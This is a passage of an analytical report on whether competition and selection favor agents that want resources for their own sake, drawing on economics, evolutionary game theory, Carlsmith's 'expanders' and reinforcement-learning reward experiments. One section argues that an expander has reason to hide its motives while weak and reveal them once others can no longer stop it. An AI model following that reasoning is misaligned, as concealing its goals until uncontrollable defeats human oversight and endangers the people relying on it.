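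Researchers can also ask people what they would do in situations where their motives conflict. A wish to leave money and a fear of future expenses explain low spending in retirement equally well, so for *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (2007), Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues designed a "strategic" survey to separate the two. The answers suggested that strong bequest motives are too common to ignore. Many people also disliked the prospect of relying on Medicaid, the American public program that pays for care when people can't afford it. Such surveys work only if people know what they would do and answer honestly.

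### Conduct near the last date

The two types should differ most clearly when the time for accumulation runs out. The farmer who wants bread starts milling two seasons before the end, while the farmer who wants corn keeps planting. The change is easy to see, but it comes too late for selection to have much effect.

For people, the last date is death, and some have more warning of it than others. Kopczuk (2007), in *Bequest and Tax Planning*, studied estate tax returns filed for wealthy Americans in 1977. People who died instantly left estates 10 to 18 percent larger than those who died after a long illness. Medical bills and lost income were too small to explain the gap. Most likely, people who knew they were dying rearranged their property to reduce estate tax.

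The wealthy people Kopczuk studied would have saved more tax by planning their estates earlier. Kopczuk concludes that the wealthy care who inherits, but care more about keeping their wealth while they are alive. People who simply wanted their children to be rich would have given them the money sooner. Some may have kept it because they loved wealth, but others may have put off planning because they didn't like to think about death.

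Studies of later deaths also find that people move wealth when they expect to die. *Wealth, gifts and estate planning at the end of life* (Sturrock, Groot and Möhlmann, 2022) found that the wealth of single people with children falls substantially in anticipation of death, and that gifts to the children account for 92 percent of the fall. *Giving with a warm hand*, which covers all deaths in the Netherlands from 2006 to 2013, links deaths that were not sudden to lower wealth. The gap was largest, about 24 percent of financial wealth, for single people who died of cancer.

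These gifts don't use up the family's wealth, so they don't count as spending for the purposes of selection. If anything, an owner who keeps everything until death leaves the family poorer, because more of the estate goes to tax. A love of holding wealth personally can thus reduce a family's share of wealth over several generations.

### Burning resources for speed

The expander in Carlsmith's 2025 talk burns a whole galaxy to travel 1 percent faster. An agent that wants to use galaxies, whether for happy lives or paperclips, would normally refuse. It might still burn some resources for speed, because traveling 1 percent faster brings in about 3 percent more territory. With no rivals, it should burn up to about 2.9 percent of the enlarged territory for the extra speed, while the expander would burn all of it.

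An agent that refuses loses much more when it has a rival. Suppose a user of galaxies and an expander start 2.5 million light-years apart, roughly the distance from our galaxy to Andromeda. The expander travels 1 percent faster, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. In the direction away from the expander, the user has a head start of 2.5 million light-years, which the expander makes up after 250 million light-years. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the user ends up with a ball of space about 250 million light-years across, less than a millionth of the reachable volume.

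The user could burn some galaxies to keep up, and the result would then depend on how many journeys one galaxy can power. If a burned galaxy can send probes to ten others at the higher speed, the user has to burn only about one galaxy in ten. If each galaxy can power only one journey, the user has to burn nearly everything it captures. The expander has a decisive advantage only when the higher speed takes this much energy. It has none if dust limits both sides to the same speed.

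Two users of galaxies would both be better off if neither burned any, so they have reason to agree not to. Carlsmith points out that such an agreement wouldn't work with an expander, because it likes burning galaxies.

Burning is easy to see, but the warning might come late. If the expander's probes travel at 99.9 percent of the speed of light from a galaxy a million light-years away, the light from the burning arrives only about a thousand years before they do. Burning also identifies only one kind of terminal accumulator. A miser would not burn its galaxies, and neither would a grower unless the extra speed gained it more resources than it burned.

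### Methods an agent refuses to use

Carlsmith mentions several other ways good values could be a handicap. An agent with such values might refuse to lie, steal, or use a strategy that involves suffering or tyranny. It might also have to protect fragile biological humans whom its rival would ignore.

Buhler worked out one such case in detail, using two groups that compete to colonize space. The first has "humane values", meaning it values things like pleasure and wants to prevent suffering. The second, the "positive utilitarians", also values pleasure but has no objection to suffering. Buhler defines an agent's disvalue penalty as the amount of what it considers bad that it would have to cause to create as much as possible of what it considers good. If the humane group would cause 3 units of suffering for every 10 units of value by expanding as fast as it could, its penalty is 3/10. The positive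 utilitarians' penalty is always zero because they consider nothing bad.

The humane group therefore has a reason to be careful that the other group lacks. The obvious reply is Shulman's, that it should expand first and pursue its values later. Buhler thinks this works fairly well for creating happy lives but much less well for preventing suffering, for three reasons:

- A war with another civilization could cause enormous suffering, so the humane group has to work out how to avoid one before the two meet.
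- Colonists might find it useful to run simulations or other software that can suffer. If the group waits until the race is over to consider this, the suffering will already have happened.
- The group's values might drift, or somebody might tamper with them. Its colonies could then create suffering on a vast scale, so it has to guard against this from the start.

The humane group may also be less willing to race. Buhler notes that people who worry about suffering today are often skeptical of colonizing space. They may object more strongly to suffering they cause than to suffering they fail to prevent. Some might join the faster group and argue for caution from within it, but Buhler expects them to lose influence because they would slow the group down.

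Buhler is very uncertain how strong this effect is. Much depends on whether the caution takes time once or at every step. In the version of Shulman's race with random delays, each lineage of probes makes ten million hops and typically finishes about 3,000 years early or late. If the humane group spent a century planning before its first launch, it would lose most of the nearby stars but few of the distant ones, provided its neighbors let its probes pass. If it spent one extra day on safety checks at every hop, the delays would add up to about 27,000 years, and it would lose nearly all the distant stars. The checks would add far less delay if each colony could run them while building its next probes.

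Even if the effect is strong, it doesn't favor terminal accumulators in general. Buhler's positive utilitarians are instrumental accumulators, since they want territory for the pleasure they can create there. They do well because they are willing to use any method. A terminal accumulator that also cares about honesty would refuse some methods, and only a pure accumulator is certain to refuse none. In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted being free to choose the rival in such comparisons, and said that a rival with bad values might have scruples too.

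If an agent turns down a profitable method, an observer can infer that it cares about something besides resources, or that it fears being caught. Using the method is less informative, because many instrumental accumulators would use it too.

### Taking risks

In some situations, wanting as much wealth as possible is a serious handicap. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and anyone can bet on heads at even money. Every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so an agent that wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything on every toss. The first tails ruins it, and its chance of surviving ten tosses is 0.6 percent.

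In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to bet for the fastest long-run growth. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of its wealth on each toss, the logarithm of its wealth rises on average by

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

A bettor that always stakes 20 percent of its wealth (f = 0.2) has the highest long-run growth rate, about 2 percent per toss. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 tosses.

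| Share of wealth staked | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about $9,500 | about $2,300 |
| 20% | about $3.2 million | about $10,500 |
| 40% | about $270 billion | about $12 |
| 100% | about $14 trillion trillion | nothing |

The enormous averages in the last two rows come from runs of luck that almost nobody will ever have.

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin with these odds. Players could keep up to $250, and they would have had about a 95 percent chance of reaching that limit by steadily staking 10 to 20 percent of their money. Only 21 percent reached it, and 28 percent went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss at some point. Presumably all the players wanted more money, but few knew how to bet to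 get it.

A large population of reckless bettors can do very well for a while. Suppose a million agents stake everything on each toss and another million follow the Kelly rule, each with its own coin. After 20 tosses, only about 37 of the reckless agents will have any money left, but they will own about 95 percent of all the wealth. After 50 tosses, almost certainly none of them will have anything. An observer who stopped watching after 20 tosses would wrongly conclude that selection favors the reckless agents.

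Either type of agent can be reckless, because recklessness depends on how an agent values additional resources. An agent that wants resources to create happy lives, and values the billionth life as much as the first, has reason to maximize expected wealth and would stake everything on a favorable bet. An agent that wants wealth for its own sake would follow the Kelly rule exactly if its satisfaction rose with the logarithm of its wealth. Goals that are hard to satisfy help a trader in a growing economy by encouraging saving, but they can ruin a gambler who bets at fixed odds.

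In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else bets. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that such a market selects for whichever rule makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest on average. The trader who combines the highest saving rate with accurate bets wins, and prices settle where they would be if that trader were alone in the market. An instrumental accumulator would choose this rule if it had correct beliefs, valued consumption logarithmically and had a discount factor at least as high as any other trader's saving rate.

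They also showed that rational traders can lose to irrational ones. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and save at the same rate. One knows the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time but dislikes big swings, so she puts 55 percent of her money on heads and 45 percent on tails. The other wrongly believes the chance is 58 percent and divides his money 58 to 42. After 1,000 tosses with the expected 600 heads, he owns almost 99 percent of their combined wealth. In the model behind the survival index, cautious traders don't lose out this way, because traders there also choose how much to save.

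An agent might also want the largest share of wealth rather than the largest amount. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) analyzes two investors who divide their money between two assets. If one investor's wealth has a higher average logarithmic growth rate, its share approaches 100 percent in the long run. If one follows the Kelly rule, the other should too. But if one takes slightly more risk than Kelly recommends and the contest has a fixed end, a poorer rival that wants the largest expected share should take slightly less, and a richer rival slightly more. A terminal accumulator that cares about its share could therefore reveal itself by changing its investments in response to a rival's, though any agent that expected to need a large share later would do the same.

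In the table below, the terminal accumulator is a pure accumulator that wants its own wealth to grow, unless the row names another kind.

| Sign | Instrumental accumulator | Terminal accumulator | Can an observer see it? | Effect on growth before planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very good offer on the final good now | Accepts if the price is low enough | Refuses if it can't resell | Yes, but such offers are rare | Slightly slows the instrumental accumulator |
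| Resources useless for the final goal | Declines unless they help it compete | A collector takes them | Yes, if we know the goal | Usually slows the collector |
| A trusted ally that earns more | Hands over its resources | Keeps them | Yes | Favors the instrumental accumulator's goal |
| Having enough | Stops trying to grow, if its goal has a limit | Keeps growing | Yes, but it can look like caution | Slows agents with limited goals |
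| Conduct near the last date | Prepares to spend | Keeps accumulating | Yes | Little, because it comes so late |
| Burning resources for speed | Burns only what the extra speed repays | An expander burns everything | Yes, perhaps with little warning | Favors expanders where speed decides ownership |
| Methods the agent refuses to use | Depends on its goals | Refuses none | Only when a method is tempting | Slows any agent with costly scruples |
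| Risk | Depends on how it values more resources | Depends on how it values more resources | Yes, over many bets | Ruins agents of either type that stake everything |

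## What changes when competitors can see an agent's motives

Two funds that make the same investments can earn different returns if other people know each fund's aims. A supplier who likes hospitals might give the hospital trustees a discount. A lender might charge them more than it charges the fund that aims only for growth, because it expects the trustees to start spending their capital in 2100.

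Economists study the effect of visible motives in models of the evolution of preferences. Agents in these models do whatever best satisfies their own preferences, but selection depends only on their material gains, such as money or food, and types that gain more become more common. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys when selection favors agents that want only material gain for themselves. Such an agent closely resembles one that wants its wealth to grow as an end in itself, so these models test whether wanting resources is the best way to get them.

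### When nobody can see motives

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied people who interact in many separate groups and can't see one another's preferences. In nearly all the settings they considered, a population of people who want only their own material gain can resist a few newcomers with other preferences. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, gives the basic reason. If opponents can't tell two types apart, they treat both alike, so the type that responds most profitably gains the most. An agent that wants only material gain will look for that response.

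This result doesn't show that selection favors agents that acquire resources for their own sake over patient agents that acquire them as a means. Alger and Weibull prove that self-interested agents outperform only types that are "behaviorally distinct", meaning types that never choose an action a self-interested agent could have chosen in the same position. Until 2100, the hospital trustees choose the same actions as the fund whose only goal is growth, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

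The result also requires a large, well-mixed population. Suppose two agents get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a well-mixed population, cheats do better. But if rare cooperators meet each other more than half the time, they average more than 1 and do better than the cheats, even if nobody can see their motives.

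In a small population, an agent can increase its share of total wealth by harming others. If two rivals have 100 units each and one gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's, its share rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. With a thousand equal rivals, the same act would lower its share.

### When motives are visible

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that when motives are visible, wanting only material gain is rarely the best way to get it. In almost every game they consider, and for almost any kind of bias in what an agent wants, some amount of the bias increases the agent's material gain. A slight bias moves the agent only slightly away from its most profitable action, so the agent loses very little. But opponents who see the bias change their own behavior, and this can help the agent much more than the slight change in its own action hurts it.

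A market like one that Alger and Weibull describe shows both effects. Two firms make the same product, and the profit on each unit is $120 minus $1 for every unit they make in total. Suppose the first firm also likes selling for its own sake and values each sale at $3 on top of the profit.

| What the firms want | Units made by first firm | Units made by second firm | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
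|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 40 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| First also values each sale at $3, but the second doesn't know | 41.5 | 40 | $1,598 | $1,540 |
| First also values each sale at $3, and the second knows | 42 | 39 | $1,638 | $1,521 |
| First also values each sale at $30, and the second knows | 60 | 30 | $1,800 | $900 |
| Both value each sale at $24, and both know | 48 | 48 | $1,152 | $1,152 |

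A taste for selling costs the first firm about $2 while it is hidden from the second firm. Once the second firm knows about the taste, it expects the first to flood the market and cuts its own production, which raises the first firm's profit by about $40. If both firms can develop the taste, selection settles on a taste worth about $24 per sale, and both firms end up poorer than if neither had it.

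The advantage here comes from a preference for selling rather than for money. A firm that wanted wealth for its own sake would aim only for profit, and so would a firm that wanted the profit to fund hospitals, so both would behave like the firms in the first row. Either could gain the advantage by hiring a manager who loves to sell.

In other settings, selection favors concern for others. Alger and Weibull give the example of hunting big game, where each hunter's effort makes the other's more productive. A hunter who is known to care about a partner's catch works harder, so the partner works harder too. In a model of this kind by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth, selection can favor agents that put nearly half the weight on their partner's gain.

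Visible motives also make it easier for cooperators to find each other. In the cheating example, agents that like mutual cooperation can cooperate with their own kind and cheat everyone else. They get 2 from each other and 1 from the cheats, while the cheats always get 1. Alger and Weibull report that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a more general result in 2007. When motives are visible in two-player games with a limited number of choices, a population can't remain stable if its members could all do better by playing some other strategy.

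Heifetz and colleagues proved their results for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, like the firms choosing how much to make. They also studied a similar market in which firms see each other's motives imprecisely, and found that the population still doesn't settle on firms that want only profit.

### A contest between hard and flexible bargainers

Suppose pairs of agents meet to divide a resource. If they share it, each gets 5. If a hard bargainer meets an agent that yields, the hard bargainer gets 8 and the other gets 2. If two hard bargainers meet, they fight, and each ends up with −5. This is a variant of the Hawk-Dove game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* presents the usual form, in which an agent that yields gets nothing.

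Suppose everyone can see that the hard bargainers will never back down. The other agents are flexible. They yield to hard bargainers, because 2 is better than −5, and they can make binding agreements to share with each other. If a fraction h of the population is hard, the average results are:

- hard bargainers: 8 × (1 − h) − 5 × h = 8 − 13h
- flexible bargainers: 5 × (1 − h) + 2 × h = 5 − 3h

The first hard bargainer gets almost 8 per meeting while everyone else gets about 5, so hard bargainers become more common. As they do, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. The two averages are equal when hard bargainers make up 30 percent of the population, so it settles there. Everyone then averages 4.1, less than the 5 they would get with no hard bargainers. More destructive fights make hard bargainers rarer. If each side of a fight ended up with −50, only about 5 percent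 of the population would be hard bargainers.

Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that a stable mixture of rational and aggressive agents can arise in games of this kind. In their version, two flexible agents can't make a binding agreement, so each sometimes risks bargaining hard. With the payoffs above, flexible agents would then do worse against each other, and the population would settle at about 36 percent hard bargainers.

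An agent that only looked committed would do even better. It could take 8 from flexible agents and still yield when it met a real hard bargainer. In a population with 30 percent hard bargainers, the first such impostor would average 6.2. But as impostors became more common, flexible agents would eventually stop believing them. Commitment therefore keeps its advantage only if it is hard to fake.

Whether toughness survives also depends on the rules of bargaining. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) studies a game where one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. Agents committed to rejecting low offers die out unless the side making the offer can see the commitment. In another game, where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost everything they are bargaining over. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary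 role of toughness in bargaining*, identify a class of bargaining procedures under which selection favors moderate toughness. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, model war and find that irrationally tough agents get better bargains but also fight more wasteful conflicts.

### Which agents would refuse to yield

Under these payoffs, an agent that cares only about wealth, and wants it for its own sake, is no less willing to compromise than one that wants wealth as a means. It counts its own losses because it wants its wealth to grow, so when it meets an opponent that won't back down, it prefers 2 to −5 and yields. The hospital trustees yield for the same reason.

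An agent refuses to yield if, by its own values, conceding is no better than fighting. A collector might want a whole island and care nothing for part of it. A ruler might find giving up any territory unbearable. An instrumental accumulator can be like this too. Suppose the trustees of a small charity need 8 units to build the only hospital they care about, and have no other way to get them. They can't build it with either 2 units or −5, so they lose nothing by holding out.

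Carlsmith's expanders may also be hard bargainers. They don't mind if a fight destroys resources, so the −5 may not deter them as it does everyone else. If other agents know this, they have reason to give way. But this advantage comes from indifference to waste, which most terminal accumulators don't share.

### When others refuse to deal

In the contest, flexible agents have to deal with whomever they meet. Suppose instead that they can turn an opponent down and look for another, and that each search lowers their payoff by 1. While hard bargainers are rare, a flexible agent that turns one down will probably find a flexible partner next and end up with about 4, which is better than yielding for 2. All the flexible agents therefore refuse, and the hard bargainer gets nothing. Refusing remains worthwhile until two-thirds of the population are hard bargainers, when finding a flexible partner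 takes three searches on average.

Flexible agents might also act together to shut out a hard bargainer. If a hundred of them each lose 3 by dealing with it, they lose 300 in total. They would gain by giving up a combined 20 to exclude it, although each would prefer that the others contribute.

Carlsmith argues that expanders give others a particularly strong reason to act against them. Two ordinary countries in an arms race can both gain from a treaty if each trusts the other to keep it. But an expander that values building weapons for its own sake would refuse such a treaty, just as it would refuse to stop burning galaxies. Disarming first as a gesture of goodwill wouldn't help its neighbors, because the expander would keep arming anyway. They may therefore have to match its weapons or keep it from becoming powerful.

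Carlsmith suggests that people might have to forbid creating agents with such values, or limit military power and settlement in space. But an authority strong enough to enforce these rules could become tyrannical or halt progress. The rules would also do nothing about expanders that had already grown powerful in another civilization.

A terminal accumulator that only wants to grow doesn't pose this problem. It dislikes waste as much as the hospital trustees do, so it would sign a treaty to limit weapons if it expected the other side to comply. Neighbors that could see its motives would have no more reason to refuse such a treaty than if it were an instrumental accumulator, though they might prefer to help an agent whose eventual plans they liked.

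Visible motives can also help instrumental accumulators that share a goal, because they can safely pool their resources once each is sure what the others want. Such a group could combine the advantages of both types of bargainer by sharing internally and visibly refusing to yield to outsiders. Its members would average 8 − 3h, which is always 3 more than flexible agents get. They would spread through the whole population unless outsiders could pass as members or refuse to deal with them. Terminal accumulators could do the same if they all wanted their group to be rich, but those that each wanted personal wealth would need enforceable contracts.

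### When a visible motive helps or hurts

Agents that visibly refuse to compromise do best against opponents that can't avoid them and must face them alone, such as neighbors on a border. They do worst when they need willing partners, because others can see that they won't compromise and stay away. An agent usually needs partners most while it is small. A faction planning interstellar expansion might need lenders, engineers and permission to launch, so anyone who understood its plans early could stop it fairly easily. Once it could live off its own territory, it would lose little if nobody traded with it.

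An expander therefore has reason to hide its motives while it is weak and reveal them once others can no longer stop it. Its early preparations may not reveal its motives either. An essay on war from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, cites Robert Jervis's 1978 point that arming reveals little about a country's intentions. A country that fears attack and one that plans to attack may both build weapons.

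Better ways to prove motives would make them harder to hide. If the hospital trustees could easily show a lender or a neighbor what they wanted, they would often have reason to do so. An agent that refused to do the same would then attract suspicion, although some would refuse only to protect their privacy or bargaining position.

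## Why agents with limited foresight come to value resources for themselves

So far in this report, the hospital trustees have understood that a larger fund will build more hospitals. Many agents can't make that inference, or make it slowly and with mistakes. A young squirrel that likes burying nuts will have food in January even if it has never seen a winter, while one that wanted only to survive might starve because it would have to work out for itself that burying nuts would help.

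Selection can therefore favor agents that want resources for their own sake. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out when directly desiring something useful works better than trying to reason about its uses, and how strong the desire should be.

### Tastes as inherited knowledge

Biological selection depends on offspring, so it is puzzling that people want food for its own sake and not just as a way to have more children. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain this by the difference between what a lineage can learn and what an individual can learn. Food has helped animals survive throughout their history, so selection has had time to build in a taste for it. But the location of food changes too fast for selection to track, so each animal has to find it for itself. An animal that likes food and looks for it uses both kinds of information.

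Learning the value of food from experience would take too long. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that a person has too few children to show which choices lead to more of them. Robson compares a taste for food to the scoring system of a chess program such as Deep Blue. The program can look only a few moves ahead, so it scores each position partly by the pieces each side has left. Pieces matter only as a means of winning, but the program scores them as if they were valuable in themselves.

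Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, turned this idea into a model. Suppose an animal must decide whether to gather some food. Its chance of surviving long enough to reproduce is p if it gathers the food and q if it doesn't. The animal sees only imperfect signs of these chances, and it converts every sign into an estimate by the same rule, even though some signs are more reliable than others. It gets 1 unit of satisfaction from surviving and y units from the act of gathering, so it gathers when

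y + (its estimate of p) − (its estimate of q) > 0

An animal with y = 0 gathers food purely as a means. Selection favors the value of y that gives the highest survival rate. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that, at this value, the animal is undecided about gathering exactly when gathering makes no difference, on average, to its real chance of survival.

Selection favors a taste for gathering if an animal without one would underrate gathering in close cases, when it can barely decide whether to gather, and a dislike of gathering if the animal would overrate it in those cases. Wanting food purely as a means works best only for an animal that judges close cases correctly on average. Similarly, a love of growth would help a board of trustees that tended to undervalue investments in close cases but harm one that already overvalued them.

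In one example, the animal knows p, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The true value of q is always one-third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The best value of y is then also one-third. The table shows the resulting chances of survival.

| Animal | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| No taste for gathering (y = 0) | 50.0% |
| Moderate taste (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
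| Overwhelming taste (y = 1), so it always gathers | 50.0% |
| No taste for gathering, but knows the true value of q | 55.6% |

By the share equation, animals with the moderate taste would take about 190 generations to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of a population whose other members lack it. Animals with accurate knowledge do better than animals with any taste, and those with an overwhelming taste do no better than those with none.

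The best strength for a taste also depends on how reliable the animal's judgment is. Suppose that when the animal thinks gathering makes no difference to its survival, gathering actually raises its chance of survival by 10 percentage points on average. The best y is 0.2 if each extra point in the animal's estimate goes with half a point of real benefit, and 1 if it goes with only a tenth of a point. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people find it so hard to suppress a blink or a cough, since they rarely have reliable information that doing so would be a good idea.

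Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion about how much of something an animal should want. Suppose the experience of past generations suggests storing 10 kilograms of fat for the winter, while this year's signs suggest 4. If the inherited information is three times as precise, the best amount is 8.5 kilograms. An animal that wanted only offspring and knew only this year's signs would store 4. It would store 8.5 if it also had a direct desire to store close to 10 kilograms, with three times the weight of its desire for offspring. If this year's signs were nine times as precise as the inherited information, the direct desire should have a ninth of the weight of the desire for offspring, and the animal would store 4.6.

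They illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are more dangerous overall. An inborn fear of bears is useful because people rarely have a good reason to approach one. But people often have a good reason to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision to their judgment.

In the fat example, the animal directly desires a particular amount of fat, and if it had 12 kilograms it would want to lose some. This is very different from wanting resources without limit. The theory also applies only to things that have been useful for long enough for selection to act on them. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, note that people can't have evolved a taste for the drive-through breakfast line, though they did evolve to enjoy relief from hunger.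 A taste for wealth in general could evolve this way only if such wealth had been useful for many generations.

A taste that suits one situation may also be wrong for another. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but judge poorly whether to eat a steak already at hand, since famines come without warning. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can then favor a moderate liking for steak combined with a dislike of leaving one uneaten. An agent with this kind of taste for resources would find it hard to pass up anything within reach but, unlike a pure accumulator, might not go looking for more.

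### Experiments with learning programs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, a number that its designers attach to certain events. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried thousands of possible rewards and compared how much the resulting programs ate, because a program's success, or "fitness", depended only on eating.

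In one experiment, each program lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating relieved hunger for only one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but the program couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners that held food and water varied from one life to the next, so every program had to learn where to go.

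The best of the 3,240 rewards they tried was:

| State of the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

Since the program is hungry most of the time, the difference between the first two rows matters most. That difference is a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward that did better than the best food-only reward penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the reward for quenching thirst was too high, programs drank more but didn't eat often enough.

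A second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. Food in a box escaped if the program didn't eat it immediately after opening the box. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe two versions in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, closed boxes always contained food and programs lived for 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards gave 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box while hungry, compared with 0.3 or 0.7 for having eaten. In the second, programs lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best reward again gave opening a box a higher value than other hungry states, so programs spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, while programs with a food-only reward still had to learn.

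In the third experiment, which gave the most extreme result, a program searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only from the same square. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The program planned its moves carefully, but it had no record of which corridors it had just checked and kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The researchers added a reward for actions the program hadn't taken recently.

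| What the program got rewards for | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and, with a larger weight, actions it hadn't taken recently | 408.7 |

The program that wanted only to eat usually got stuck, and did much worse than one that wanted nothing at all.

The programs in the first two experiments instead had too little time to learn. With a long enough life in an unchanging environment, a program rewarded only for food would have learned the best behavior anyway. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, which used simulated evolution to find rewards, likewise predicts that such searches will be most useful when lives are short or when environments vary or change.

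These experiments suggest that selection can favor agents that want useful things for their own sake, but they don't suggest that it favors agents that want only resources. Food decided the contest, so the program that wanted only food was most like a pure accumulator. It lost to programs that also wanted water, open boxes or new experiences. If wealth decided the contest, selection might similarly favor agents that liked exploring or tinkering over agents that wanted only wealth.

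A direct desire can mislead an agent when conditions change. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, mentions artificial sweeteners, which set off taste receptors for sugar without providing energy. A desire can also outlast its usefulness, as when AI agents that had learned to open chests with keys collected more keys than they could use.

### When habit beats planning

Even perfect planning can be a disadvantage if it takes time. In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (2015), Tomlin, Rand and colleagues simulated agents that find food, use up energy and have more offspring if their average energy is higher. An agent sometimes eats everything it finds out of habit, and sometimes plans, working out the best amount to eat now and storing the rest. Planning evens out good and bad times, which helps because a meal adds less energy when the agent is already well fed.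 But if two agents reach the same food together, one acting on habit gets it before one that stops to plan.

Each agent inherited a probability of planning, which started at zero and could change slightly between generations. Planning spread when food was scarce and the population was small. In large populations, agents competed for food more often, so habit did better. Habit also did better when food was plentiful, because stored food was then less useful. Under some conditions, the population settled on a mixture of planning and habit.

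In one set of simulations where well-fed populations grew, the spread of planning increased the population, and the extra competition for food then brought habit back. When populations needed a lot of energy just to maintain their size, however, large ones evolved enough planning to survive, while small ones died out before they could.

In another set, the population stayed at 10,000, but agents that planned and had energy to spare could make the environment richer. As food became more plentiful, agents had less need to store it, and habit spread. The improvements then decayed, food became scarce, and planning spread again. These cycles continued indefinitely in environments that started moderately rich. In poorer environments, planners never had enough energy to make improvements, and in richer ones, planning helped too little to spread.

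These habits were for eating rather than saving, so the simulation did not compare agents that accumulate resources for their own sake with agents that accumulate them as a means. But Tomlin and colleagues also let the habit evolve, so that agents could stop eating at a certain energy level and draw on stored food without planning. Planning still rose and fell, and the cycles still occurred. The same happened when agents acting on habit won contested food only somewhat more than half the time.

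These agents could calculate the best plan perfectly, and their only handicap was losing races for food. An inborn urge to seize resources could therefore help when many agents compete, even if they all understand what the resources are for. The urge would matter less to a fund that had years to choose its investments.

### Whether better planning makes direct desires unnecessary

If direct desires make up for poor planning, they should become less useful as planning improves. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They used the same three corridors, but the program could always see the worm. They varied how many steps ahead the program could plan and searched for the best reward at each depth.

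A program that couldn't plan moved at random, so its rewards made no difference. When the program could plan one to seven steps ahead, a reward for actions it hadn't taken recently helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and no reward did better than rewarding only eating.

Sorg and colleagues also compared changing a program's reward with improving its reasoning, in the version where the worm was hidden. With the best reward, a program ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. A program rewarded only for eating, but which kept track of where it had already looked, ate about 115. They conjecture that an agent with no limits on its reasoning would never need goals that differed from its designer's.

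Humans can plan much further ahead than these programs, yet they still want many things besides offspring. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes this to the order in which human abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. A craving for sugar and fat helped them survive the winter, though they could not have understood why. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already wanted.

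Yudkowsky thinks an animal that wanted only to reproduce is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew it would otherwise starve and leave no offspring. But evolution works through small changes, and adding planning to the existing desires was much easier than replacing them all with one goal and the knowledge needed to pursue it. People therefore still enjoy sweets that do them no good and sex with contraception.

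In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that this jumble will eventually give way to a single, conscious desire for more descendants. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of natural selection might do this, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Both accounts depend on selection continuing. Hanson thinks only a strong civilization-wide government could stop selection, and only until the civilization met aliens. He also fears that a civilization that stopped changing would slowly rot. He later added that there might be stable conditions in which having as many descendants as possible also served other values, although those conditions could be hard to maintain.

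If Hanson is right, better planning would simplify final goals, but it wouldn't necessarily make agents value wealth for its own sake. Agents that wanted only descendants would treat wealth as a means and spend it whenever that led to more descendants in the long run. Hanson says much the same about popularity. Descendants who lived among mobs that punished rule-breakers would try to please the mobs, but only to have more descendants. A single desire for wealth would likely result only if selection acted on wealth itself, for example among investment funds that never die or reproduce.

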